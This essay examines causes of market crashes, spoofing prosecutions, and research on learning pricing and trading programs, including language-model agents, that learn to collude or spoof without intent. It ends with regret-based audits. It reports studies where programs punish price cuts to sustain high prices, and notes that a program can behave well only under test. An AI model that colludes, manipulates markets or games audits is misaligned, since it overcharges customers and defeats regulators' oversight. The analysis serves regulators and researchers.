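After putting the orders in sequence and sorting the accounts, an investigator can test explanations. People who ask what caused a crash may want to know which order came first, which order was necessary for the crash, or whose conduct was faulty. These questions can have different answers even in a very small market.

Suppose buyers want 400 contracts at $100, 300 at $99 and 300 at $98, and the next buyers, who want 1,000, offer only $60. Ann sells 700 contracts at whatever price she can get, and Ben sells 600.

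| Who sells | Contracts sold | Lowest price |
|---|---|---|
| Ann alone | 700 | $99 |
| Ben alone | 600 | $99 |
| Ann and Ben | 1,300 | $60 |

Together, Ann's and Ben's sell orders use up all the demand for 1,000 contracts at $98 or more, and the last 300 contracts sell for $60. If Ann sells first, the chart shows a small dip after her order and a collapse after Ben's. If Ben sells first, the collapse follows Ann's order instead. Whoever sells second gets the worst prices, but the market falls to $60 either way.

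Both sales were necessary for the crash, because the price would have stopped at $99 if either had not happened. The buyers mattered just as much. If those at $99 and $98 had cancelled their orders before Ann arrived, her order alone would have brought the price down to $60. An investigator who looks only for large sellers can therefore miss half of the explanation.

If Cat also sells 600, any two of the three sellers are enough to bring the price down to $60, so no single sale is necessary any longer. Each seller can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without their sale.

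None of this shows who was at fault. Ann might be a pension fund selling as planned, while Ben might have meant to sell 60 contracts but typed an extra zero. Ben's mistake is a fault even if Ann sold first, although with only the two of them in the market, it would have done little harm without her. Averaging over both orders of arrival is another way to divide the $40 fall. The first seller moves the price by $1 and the second by $39, so each would be responsible for $20. This method treats the careful seller and the careless one alike.

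Anyone can remove Ann's order and recalculate, but only because the buyers in this example sit still. Real traders don't.

### The rival explanations for 2010

The large sale is the most obvious candidate for the cause. It produced the largest one-day change in position by any E-mini trader that year, and it came just before the fall. Kirilenko and colleagues report that during the fall, fundamental sellers sold about 34,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The algorithm sold a similar number, 35,000, although it was not the only fundamental seller.

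The sale wasn't enough by itself to cause the crash, however. After the five-second pause, the algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, and it finished by about 2:51 while the price was rising. It sold roughly 7,000 contracts a minute in that period, against 2,600 a minute during the fall. Since the seller and its rule were the same, the difference must lie largely in how many buyers there were.

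The people responsible for the market read the report in ways that suited them. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit", though he also described the markets going into shock when the sale began. CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, emphasised the bad news from Europe and maintained that its markets had functioned properly throughout the day, which it has an obvious interest in saying. The pause did work as designed, but that does not show the market was functioning properly, because a safeguard can work even when a market has run out of buyers.

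Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, another early suspect, stayed in the market. People had suspected them partly because they assumed the traders had fled. The 16 high-frequency accounts handled 28.6% of the volume on 6 May, down from 34.2% over the previous three days. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups were far too small to absorb the sale. The researchers think that arbitrageurs took on most of the excess.

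To see whether the fast traders changed their behavior, the researchers compared the change in these traders' holdings in each second with the price change in that second and the 20 seconds before. For the fast traders, the relationship was statistically much the same while the price was falling as on normal days, but it changed for the slower market makers.

A trading strategy can do damage in unusual conditions even if it hasn't changed. On the three normal days, high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of the buying that traded at once against waiting sell orders, but 58% of the last 100 contracts before a price rise. The pattern for sales was nearly the same. Taking the last orders at a price just before it moves costs slower traders a little on a calm day, but it could cost them much more when hardly any orders are left. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders also sold about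 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell considerably further.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The abstract of the final version reports only that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. The researchers were right to narrow the claim, because holdings and prices affect each other, and they say that their comparison doesn't support conclusions about cause. Their work also isn't an independent check on the official account, because the SEC and CFTC relied on an early draft for part of what they wrote about the E-mini.

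Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, examine the links between markets. Normally, a large seller of futures can reach buyers in many places, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell something equivalent elsewhere. If arbitrage stops, the seller has only the buyers on that one venue, and the same order moves the price much further. According to an article about their research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices for the same stock diverged across venues just before the crash, and the stocks where this happened first were the first to crash.

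This explains why a market with enormous total volume could run short of buyers in one place. It also fits what happened after the pause, if the pause gave arbitrageurs time to return. But the timing also allows that prices may drift apart because they are already starting to fall too fast for traders to keep up, in which case the broken links are a symptom of the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. They also show that such an event can be extremely costly for the large seller, so it is hard to believe that the fund company wanted a crash.

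### The trader in Hounslow

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in Hounslow, west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they trade. According to the charges, his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price came near. On 6 May these orders at times totalled about $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all the sell orders in the book. The authorities argued that the orders helped create the imbalance that led to the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

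Kirilenko and colleagues had some of the best data on the 2010 Flash Crash, but it covered only completed trades. A spoofer's fake orders are meant never to become trades, so the choice of records left the study unable to detect spoofing as a cause.

Sarao's guilty plea settles the question of his own conduct, but it doesn't show that his orders were necessary for the crash. According to the authorities' timeline, he switched the program off at about 2:40, some five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. Researchers who later examined the entire order book at millisecond resolution, including cancelled orders, thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing caused the crash, though they attached strong warnings to any claim about causes. His spoofing may still have played a smaller role. Two hours of apparent selling pressure could have persuaded some buyers to leave, and they might not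 have come back at once when the fake orders vanished. That is plausible, but nobody can confirm it from the records, because traders who stay away place no orders.

Several claims have held up. The fund company sold on the scale that the regulators described, E-mini buyers almost disappeared, high-frequency traders stayed but took on little risk, and Sarao broke the law. Better data also settled a dispute about the fund company's algorithm. Nanex, a market data firm, had argued that the company never sent orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately.

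Data alone can't settle whether the crash would have happened without the large sale, or without Sarao's orders. An investigator would have to know how thousands of other traders would have reacted to a different order book. The rules for those reactions were in the traders' programs, and the exchange's records show only what the rules produced on one afternoon. A simulated market could rerun the day without one of the orders, but the result would depend on the reactions its builders assumed. The strongest case for a necessary cause is the large sale, which came when the market was already short of buyers, and the case for Sarao's orders is much weaker.

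### Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014

Regulators had an even harder case four years later, in the market for US government bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45 on the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year bond, which falls when the price rises, fell sharply and then climbed back. Over the day it moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points, as the law firm Proskauer noted, but it closed only 0.06 points below its opening level. A range that wide is very rare in this market, which is one of the most heavily traded in the world.

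The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve Board, New York Fed, SEC and CFTC investigated and published the *Joint Staff Report* in July 2015. Their analysis "did not reveal a clear, single cause", but they could rule out some easy answers. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, pointed out that weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, well before the sudden move. Trading never stopped, and volume reached a record.

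The investigators did find conditions that made a large move more likely. Some investors who had bet on rising interest rates were closing those positions that day and in the days before. After the retail figures came out, banks and high-speed trading firms changed how they traded in response to the volatility. The quantity of waiting orders dropped steeply in the hour before the move, so each trade could shift the price further. As in 2010, heavy trading hid this shortage.

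The investigators found no order comparable to the 75,000 contracts that could explain the move. Many moderate orders may have combined to move the price, as with Ann, Ben and Cat, so that removing any one of them would have changed little. An important order may also have been missing from the data. The New York Fed's *Oct 15 Joint Staff Report Overview* lists records from the futures exchange and from two platforms where professional traders deal with each other, but no trades between dealers and their customers. If a large investor prompted the move by calling a bank, the investigators would have seen only the bank's later trades. They also sorted accounts by type of firm, such as bank or trading company, rather than by behavior, as Kirilenko and colleagues did. That shows who traded, but a bank may place one order to serve a customer and the next to bet its own money.

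The report is less satisfying than the one on the 2010 crash, and arguably more reliable for that reason. In 2010 there was one very large order, and it was tempting to treat it as the whole cause.

### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

A more recent crash shows how much an investigator can learn from the order of events without a common set of records. On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell steeply. Many traders had bought with borrowed money. When a trader's collateral no longer covers the losses, the exchange forcibly closes the position by selling into the falling market. The most widely quoted count put these forced closures at about $19 billion in a day. The real total was probably higher, because Binance, the largest exchange, publishes at most one forced closure per second for each contract.

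Some traders blamed Binance for the crash. Many of them had put up USDe, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as collateral, and its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance responded with a timeline in which the market hit bottom between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and the token's severe fall began only after 21:36.

If those times are right, the token's collapse can't have caused the market's low, although it could have forced more traders out afterwards. But Binance was defending itself with its own records, and no regulator has access to the order books of all the exchanges involved. The timeline also doesn't resolve the complaint about Binance's conduct, because an exchange can value collateral badly without starting a crash. Binance paid about $283 million to users who lost money when USDe and two other tokens fell below their expected value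 on its platform.

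## Judging manipulation and collusion when no one intended them

Records can show which orders a trader sent, but some offences also depend on the trader's intent. Suppose a firm offers to sell 50 contracts at $101 and withdraws the offer 300 milliseconds later. The order book would look the same whatever the firm's reason. The firm may have been removing an out-of-date offer after the price in a related market jumped, which is lawful and routine. Or it may have wanted the offer to look like selling pressure so that it could buy five contracts more cheaply, which is spoofing, the offence Sarao admitted.

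In American futures markets, spoofing is an offence under the Commodity Exchange Act, which Congress amended in 2010 to define it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must have this intent when placing the order, so a trader who decides to cancel only afterwards has not spoofed.

### How prosecutors proved intent in United States v. Coscia

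Michael Coscia was the first trader convicted under this provision, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017). *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), the opinion that upheld his conviction, describes one round of his trading in copper futures. Coscia wanted to sell five contracts at 32,755, above the market price. His program placed large buy orders at 32,740, 32,745 and 32,750, which made demand appear to surge, and the five contracts sold. The program then bid for five contracts at 32,750 and placed sell orders for 184 contracts at 32,770 and 32,765. The price dropped, the small order traded, and the program cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step per contract. Coscia made $1.4 million from tens of thousands of these rounds over ten weeks in 2011.

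Coscia argued in his defence that anyone could have traded with his large orders. Prosecutors answered with his trading record, which showed that 35.61% of his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded but only 0.08% of his large ones did. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, close to the 99.92% in his case. But a compliance director from another exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia used two sizes and canceled them at completely different rates, which is much better evidence against him than a high cancellation rate.

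The program's design supported the same conclusion. It cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, when the small order had traded in full, or when someone began to trade with a large order. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the program, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. When the CFTC asked Coscia why only the large orders had such rules, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The appeal judges held that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but that a jury could infer intent from all of it together. Coscia received a three-year sentence.

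### If the program learned the pattern itself

Now suppose that a firm trains a program to maximise trading profit and never mentions decoys. In an invented market, the program wants to buy five contracts. A decoy offer of 50 contracts lowers the price by one step 60% of the time, which saves three steps on average (5 × 0.6). If somebody trades with the decoy, the program loses two steps on each of the 50 contracts, or 100 in all. With slow cancellation this happens 5% of the time, and the tactic loses money:

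3 − 0.05 × 100 = −2

With fast cancellation it happens 0.1% of the time, and the tactic pays:

3 − 0.001 × 100 = 2.9

A program that learns from profit could therefore arrive at large orders and quick cancellations by trial and error.

If no one had intended the manipulation, much of the evidence used against Coscia would still be available. The fill rates would be just as lopsided, and an investigator with access to the program could recover its cancellation rules by running it in a simulated market and letting someone start to fill a large order. But the programmer would truthfully testify that nobody had asked for a decoy, and the firm could honestly give the same answer Coscia gave.

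A prosecutor has a stronger case once the firm's staff notice the pattern and leave the program running. That might still not be enough, because the judges in Coscia required a specific intent to cancel at the time of the order, and knowing how a program tends to behave is a weaker state of mind. The same court confirmed in August 2025 that spoofing can also count as fraud, rejecting the contrary argument of three former JPMorgan traders, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*. But fraud requires an intent to deceive, so the ruling doesn't help much against a strategy that nobody chose.

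### Pricing programs that punish price cuts

Collusion raises the same difficulty, since competition law mainly targets agreements, and programs may keep prices high without one. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to do this. Two simulated firms set prices at the same time, over and over, and customers drifted towards the cheaper one. Each firm used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation, here the recent prices of both firms. After every round it updates one entry:

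new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking one at random.

In each experiment the researchers ran 1,000 sessions until behavior settled. Prices typically ended somewhat below what a monopolist would charge and well above the competitive level, where neither firm gains by changing its price alone. The effect was weaker with three or four firms but still substantial. When one firm cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the old prices. Nobody had programmed this retaliation, and the firms could not communicate.

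Calvano and colleagues require evidence of punishment because high prices alone don't prove collusion. They cite a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits held back output even more than programs that did consider the future. Programs without memory can't punish anyone, so they had probably failed to learn the most profitable action.

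Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the pricing experiment and measured the punishment. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for a round, and compared the two versions. A rival maximizing only its current-round profit would match 29% to 44% of the cut. The Q-learning rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the firm that had cut first lost money.

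### Two routes to restraint in trading

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved the experiment to a financial market. Their traders know what an asset is worth and compete to profit from it. For example, an asset might be worth $1.20 more than its current price, with each share bought raising the price by one cent and all buyers paying the final price.

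| A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $0.80 | $16.00 | $16.00 |
| 30 | 30 | $0.60 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| 45 | 30 | $0.75 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

The competitive result is 40 shares each, since neither trader can then earn more by changing only its own order. If both hold back to 30 shares, both earn more, but either could earn an extra $2.25 by buying 45 while the other stays at 30. If both then return to 40 shares for two rounds, the trader that cheated loses $4 compared with staying at 30, so the threat of this response is enough to keep both at 30.

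The traders in the study can't see each other's orders. They see the last price and what the asset turned out to be worth, and other people's random trades also move the price. Dou and colleagues measured success as

(profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little random trading, and with many investors who ignore news and simply buy when the price falls, two Q-learning traders scored about 0.75. Their profits were about 10% above the competitive level. (In the table above, a score of 0.75 means $17.50 each, or 9% more.)

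These trading programs had learned to punish. They did not react when the researchers changed the price very slightly. After each of three larger shocks of very different sizes, both programs switched to similarly aggressive trading in the next round and traded somewhat aggressively in the round after that. When the researchers hid the last price from the programs, the score fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the threat of punishment had kept profits up.

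When there was a lot of random trading, profits were again above the competitive level, but for a different reason. The researchers forced one program to buy more aggressively for a round. It earned more, and its rival didn't react. Either program could have gained by trading harder, but neither had learned that. Suppose unrelated buyers push the price up by an extra $2. An order for 40 shares then earns $80 less than expected and an order for 30 earns $60 less, so the program lowers its profit estimate more for the larger order. It then rarely tries that order again, so it doesn't discover that the result was bad luck. After a lucky result it repeats the order, and the inflated estimate comes back down. Mistakes that favour caution therefore last longer than those that favour boldness. If all the programs share this bias, they all hold back and earn more as a result.

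Dou and colleagues call the two routes to collusion "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". More random trading weakens the first, because it makes cheating on the collusion harder to detect, and strengthens the second.

*Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. The first point is mostly a dispute over the definition of collusion. Economists usually define it as a system of rewards and punishments, and Dou and colleagues concede that their second route may not qualify even under that definition. The point about intent is the harder one, because a court has to blame somebody.

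### Whether real firms would learn this

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, first published in 2022, deny that the pricing simulations show programs systematically learning to collude by themselves. In the 2026 version, they argue that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that don't matter to a firm. The simulated competitors also start at the same moment with the same program, settings and list of possible prices, and they keep using that program although another pricing rule would earn more. Den Boer and colleagues suspect that real firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate in this way.

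The objection that these programs learn too slowly is serious. The pricing programs studied by Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, though prices began to rise much earlier. A shop that changed its price every hour would take 57 years to complete 500,000 rounds. The trading programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds, which would take from three to more than 8,000 years at one round per second of the trading day. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train such programs in simulated markets before using them. This answers the objection, but a program that learned restraint against copies of itself may face quite different competitors in a real market.

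Dou and colleagues partly accept the objection about identical programs. In a March 2025 version of their paper, they describe their work as a proof of concept and compare traders who rely on similar underlying models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a common supplier. They also think a trader would be unlikely to switch to a better program, because rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. That is hard to believe of a firm that could profit immediately by switching. Both sides of the argument give an overseer reason to ask who supplied the software and whether competitors use the same settings.

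Other critics doubt that the programs had learned anything clever. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute similar high prices to poor exploration, which would be another case of programs failing to find better actions. The design of the market matters too. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, where firms take turns setting prices, the programs settled into collusion when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they tended towards cycles that still kept prices above the competitive level.

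Tran and Yu's own trading experiment supports the sceptics' view of motive but not their view of outcome. Their Q-learning traders ended up 86% of the way from competitive trading to a cartel, even though rivals never reacted to cheating and cheating was profitable. Traders that ignored the future held back from competing even more. This was again the learning error, which disappeared when the programs could also learn from the results that untried orders would have produced.

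### Agents built on language models

Experiments with language models have had more mixed results. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different opponents, then paired it with a copy of itself.

| Opponent in training | Profit of the pair | Response to a 10% price cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Near the competitive level | None | No clear gain |
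| A rival that copies its last price | 1.50 times competitive | None | Yes |
| A rival that often undercuts it | 1.49 times competitive | Matches it in full | No |

An overseer who saw only prices and profits could not tell the last two pairs apart. The model in the second row had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so a competitor could undercut it without retaliation. Even the result in the third row is fragile, because only four of nine training runs produced a pair that enforced high prices.

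Among nine language-model agents that set prices without such training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu also cast doubt on Fish and colleagues' earlier evidence of punishment, which rested partly on a correlation between one firm's price and its rival's previous price. An agent told to care only about current profit, which has no reason to punish, produced the same correlation. The markets were simplified and the models mostly small, so the results are weak evidence of what the most capable agents would do, and Tran and Yu warn against reading them as proof that real trading systems are safe.

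Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, examine collusive strategies among learning programs that sell a limited stock, as airlines do. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, test how language-model sellers respond to pressure from an authority figure or a regulator. This matters for liability because an instruction from a person would supply some of the missing intent. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that markets of language-model agents approach the competitive price less reliably than markets of people, and treats collusion as only one possible obstacle, so an odd price in such a market may be a mistake rather than a sign of collusion.

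The reasoning that language-model agents write down is a poor replacement for Park's testimony. In one comparison, 46% of GPT-5.2's responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, and it did retaliate. Up to 16% of responses from openly available models mentioned them, but those models never followed through. A prosecutor who relied on such notes would accuse some agents of punishments they never carried out. Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market gives much better evidence but requires access to the agents. An overseer with only market data has to fall back on statistical tests such as calibrated regret.

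### Whether the route matters to those who pay

Overcharging harms a customer just as much when the seller's program was badly trained. Dou and colleagues found that trading programs made prices less informative and trading more costly for others both when they punished each other and when they shared a learning error. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the profits came mainly from investors who ignore news in the first case and from random traders in the second.

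The route matters more for the remedy. Hiding past prices from the programs stopped the punishment in the simulations, but it would do nothing about restraint that rests on a learning error. For that, a firm would have to change how its program learns. In their March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues found that profits from the learning error rose with the learning rate α and depended little on how much the programs explored. The firm could therefore retrain its program with a lower α, so that one unlucky result counts for less. It would have a selfish reason to do so, since trading harder would earn it more. A competitor with a better program could also break up the arrangement without fear of retaliation. Learned punishment removes that incentive and is likely to last longer, so overseers should worry about it more. (Programs that merely react alike to the same news aren't colluding by either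 route.)

### Liability without intent

Scopino (2020), in *Adequately Supervising the Overseers of Algo Bots*, proposes holding firms liable for careless supervision when no one can prove a guilty state of mind from a program's code. This suits the program that learned to spoof. Its owner could have found the pattern by comparing fill rates for large and small orders, and a regulator could ask why nobody did. But liability then depends on the firm's care and not on the damage, so if a careful firm's program still deceives other traders, those traders bear the loss. Firms may also put their effort into paperwork that proves diligence. The approach also needs somebody with a duty to supervise, and it is unclear who, if anyone, has that duty when a customer connects an outside agent to a brokerage account.

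Checking a firm's own records works less well for detecting collusion than for detecting manipulation. The records may show a trading program buying 30 shares at a profit, which looks normal. To detect collusion, the firm would have to test how the program reacts when a competitor trades more aggressively, which few supervisors would think to do unless a regulator required it.

Under the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a regulator can already impose an administrative penalty without proving a plan to deceive, because the regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals. Criminal liability is harder to establish. Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues that the rules still do not fully cover programs that learn to manipulate by themselves. He recommends a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation, stronger administrative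 and criminal liability, and EU-wide surveillance. He would also drop the principle that the rules treat all technologies alike, and would set requirements for AI trading in proportion to its risk.

A definition based on harm removes the need to prove intent but requires proof of an effect, which can be just as hard to establish after a crash. Special rules for AI also require a legal distinction between AI and ordinary code, and firms could design their programs to fall under whichever rules are less strict.

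The simplest response is strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its program causes no matter how careful the firm was. Victims get compensation, and the firm has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. Penalties must be large enough to account for the cases that go undetected. If regulators caught one scheme in ten, a firm that stood to gain $1.4 million would expect to lose money only if the penalty exceeded about $14 million. Penalties also work only by influencing the firm's staff, because a program doesn't respond to fines unless someone builds them into its training.

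If spoofing could be punished without proof of intent, honest market makers would bear most of the burden. Like spoofers, they cancel most of their orders, and if they feared liability for every misleading signal, they might offer fewer trades at worse prices. A rule based on the gap between fill rates for large and small orders would spare most of them, but a program could learn to keep its gap just under the limit.

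Strict liability for collusion is much harder to justify. In the example with two traders, a regulator would have to declare that 40 shares was the right amount and that buying 30 was an offence. Yet a trader may buy 30 because she is cautious or doubts her information, and she has no duty to compete as hard as possible. Liability makes more sense where a regulator can show that the programs punish competitors who trade harder, or that rival firms knowingly bought the same software to keep profits up. If a learning error is the cause, an order to retrain the program would help the people who lose money at least as much as a fine would.

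## Statistical audits that use a firm's market data and leave its code closed

An overseer needs access to a pricing program to read its code or to force a price cut in a simulated market, but Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs only a log of the firm's prices and sales. The auditor uses the log to estimate whether the firm could have earned more by charging different prices. A cartel member could have, because it keeps its price above the most profitable level given its rivals' prices in every round, while a competitive seller does not.

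### Code, simulations and logs

The economist Joseph Harrington discussed code inspection and simulated testing in 2018, and Hartline and colleagues compare their audit with both.

| Method | What the overseer needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Source code or model weights, and experts | Expensive, exposes trade secrets, reveals little about a neural network |
| Simulated testing | A working copy of the program | Covers few of the possible inputs, which may differ from those in real use |
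| Auditing logs | Prices, sales and the probability of each price, from real use | Covers only what happened, and needs a lot of data |

A firm can also build a program that behaves well only under test, as Volkswagen did with its emissions software. A log from real use avoids that problem. But simulated testing can reveal whether a program punishes competitors who cut their prices, which the log audit doesn't cover. Chassang and Ortner suggested another option in 2023, requiring the firm to attach a monitoring program that corrects its prices as it runs.

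### What the seller logs

The seller chooses from a fixed list of prices. In each round, its program gives every price on the list a probability, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and posts it. The log records the posted price, the sales, and the probabilities for each round.

The auditor needs the probabilities to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't post. For each price p in each round, the estimate is

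x̂(p) = x · 1{price = p} / π(p)

where x is the sales in that round, π(p) is the probability of posting p, and the middle term is 1 if the seller posted p and 0 if it posted anything else. Suppose one customer visits per round, and the seller charges 0.60 with probability 0.9 and 0.50 with probability 0.1. In 1,000 rounds it charges 0.50 about 100 times and makes, say, 44 sales at that price. Each of those sales counts as ten, so the auditor estimates that the seller would have made 440 sales if it had always charged 0.50.

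This works because the draw is random. If the seller cut its price only on quiet days, its sales on those days would be a poor guide to the others. The probabilities may change from round to round, since each sale gets the weight that applied when it happened. But the seller must record the probabilities honestly, and Hartline and colleagues suggest using cryptography to prove that each price came from the logged probabilities.

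### Regret in a market with two sellers

With a cost of c per unit, the seller's profit in a round is u(p) = (p − c) · x(p). Its calibrated regret is

max over σ of the average of [u(σ(p)) − u(p)]

Here σ is a replacement rule that assigns a substitute to every price the seller used, for example "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.50 instead". The average runs over all rounds and over the logged probabilities. Since each price has its own substitute, the auditor can find the best substitute for each price separately and add up the gains.

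Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two sellers whose products each customer values at random amounts between 0 and 1. The customer buys the product whose value to her exceeds its price by more, or nothing if both prices are higher than those values. The first seller's cost is 0.10 and the second's is 0.20. They charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they compete and about 0.60 and 0.66 if they collude, which raises the first seller's profit per customer from 0.159 to 0.171.

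To calculate the first seller's regret, keep the rival's price at 0.66. If the first seller charged 0.66 too, a customer would buy from one of them with probability 1 − 0.66², and from the first seller half of that time, which is 0.2822. Every cent off the price adds one customer in a hundred, so for prices up to 0.66

x(p) = 0.2822 + 0.66 − p = 0.9422 − p

| First seller's price | Share of customers who buy | Profit if cost is 0.10 | Profit if cost is 0.258 |
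|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.4422 | 0.1769 | 0.1070 |
| 0.521 | 0.4212 | 0.1773 | 0.1108 |
| 0.60 | 0.3422 | 0.1711 | 0.1170 |
| 0.66 | 0.2822 | 0.1580 | 0.1134 |

With its true cost of 0.10, the seller would earn 0.0058 more per customer at 0.50 than at 0.60. The best price is 0.521, so the seller's regret is 0.0062 if the list contains that price. The second seller has more to gain from cheating, since cutting its price from 0.66 to 0.56 would raise its profit from 0.120 to 0.130.

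These gains are small, less than 4% of profit in the first seller's case, so the audit has to be precise. The last column shows a more awkward problem, which is that if the seller's cost were 0.258, 0.60 would be its best price and its regret would be zero.

### Why low regret counts as plausible non-collusion

Hartline and colleagues call a seller plausibly non-collusive if its regret shrinks towards zero over time for at least one cost in the range the regulator considers possible. Such a seller is doing the best it can against the prices it faces, which is what economists mean by competing. It can meet this standard whatever its rivals do. Learning programs that meet the standard have existed since the 2000s, so a regulator could require it without driving pricing software out of the market.

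The definition allows prices to move together. For example, hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher then. A hotel that charges 200 on weekdays and 120 at weekends has no regret if it could not have done better by replacing either price with another on the days it used that price.

A program that keeps its price up has positive regret whether it does so because it has learned that price cuts bring retaliation or because of a learning error, so the auditor doesn't need to know which.

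The audit's most contentious choice is to hold rivals' prices fixed when calculating what a price cut would have earned. In reality a rival might match the cut an hour later, and a manager who foresees this may reasonably leave the price alone. American courts don't treat such caution as illegal in itself. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, wondered how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit amounts to such an order, though Hartline and colleagues would answer that software can comply because suitable programs are available. Even so, the audit holds programs to a stricter standard than people.

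A seller can also fail the audit without harming anyone. Suppose the first seller charges 0.30 against a competitive rival at 0.55. It earns 0.120 per customer when it could earn 0.159, so its regret is six times that of the colluding seller, even though its customers benefit from the low price. The paper argues that a firm has no good business reason to use a program that doesn't maximise profit. But a new shop may well underprice for a year to attract customers, and an audit based only on current profit would fail it. A regulator could avoid this by counting only the extra profit a seller could have earned by lowering its price.

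### How much data the audit needs

The auditor chooses a tolerated regret, r. She estimates the seller's regret at each possible cost, takes the lowest estimate and adds an error margin. The seller passes if the total is at most 2r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and a seller whose regret is at least 2r at every possible cost fails with at least the same probability. A short or uninformative log produces a wide margin, so the seller must collect enough informative data to pass.

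According to the main theorem, the number of rounds needed is

T = 2 · log(2k²/α) · (k · p_max / r)² · (1/π_min + 1)²

where k is the number of prices on the list, p_max is the highest of them, and π_min is the lowest probability that the seller ever gives to any price. Take a list of five prices from 0.40 to 0.80, with each posted in at least 1% of rounds. An auditor who wants 95% confidence and sets r at 0.003, about half the colluding seller's regret, would need 250 billion rounds. The true requirement is four times larger, because the proof relies on an error margin of r/2 and the formula achieves only r. For a shop with a million visitors a day, a trillion rounds would take more than 2,700 years.

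A useful answer might need far less data. The theorem allows for the largest possible error in each estimate, which is much larger than the typical error. By ordinary statistics, seven million rounds, which the shop would collect in a week, would give the estimated profit at 0.50 a standard error of about 0.001. This doesn't guarantee that a week of data is enough, since the auditor has to check every replacement at once, but it suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to what an audit would need in practice. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) concede that the requirement is large, consider the audit most suitable for online markets with very frequent sales, and leave a better bound as an open question.

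The seller can speed up the audit by trying unusual prices more often, but each trial costs it money. Suppose it competes honestly at 0.50 against a rival at 0.55, but posts each of the five prices at least 5% of the time. Those trials alone give it a regret of 0.006, as much as the colluding seller has. Lowering the minimum to 1% reduces the regret from trials to 0.0012, but the audit takes longer.

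### Prices that the seller never posts

In the 2024 version, the seller must give every price on the list some chance of being chosen in every round. Many honest sellers don't do this, since a shop may charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or already know that some prices are hopeless. The 2025 paper removes the requirement by testing "pessimistic regret", the highest regret compatible with the log.

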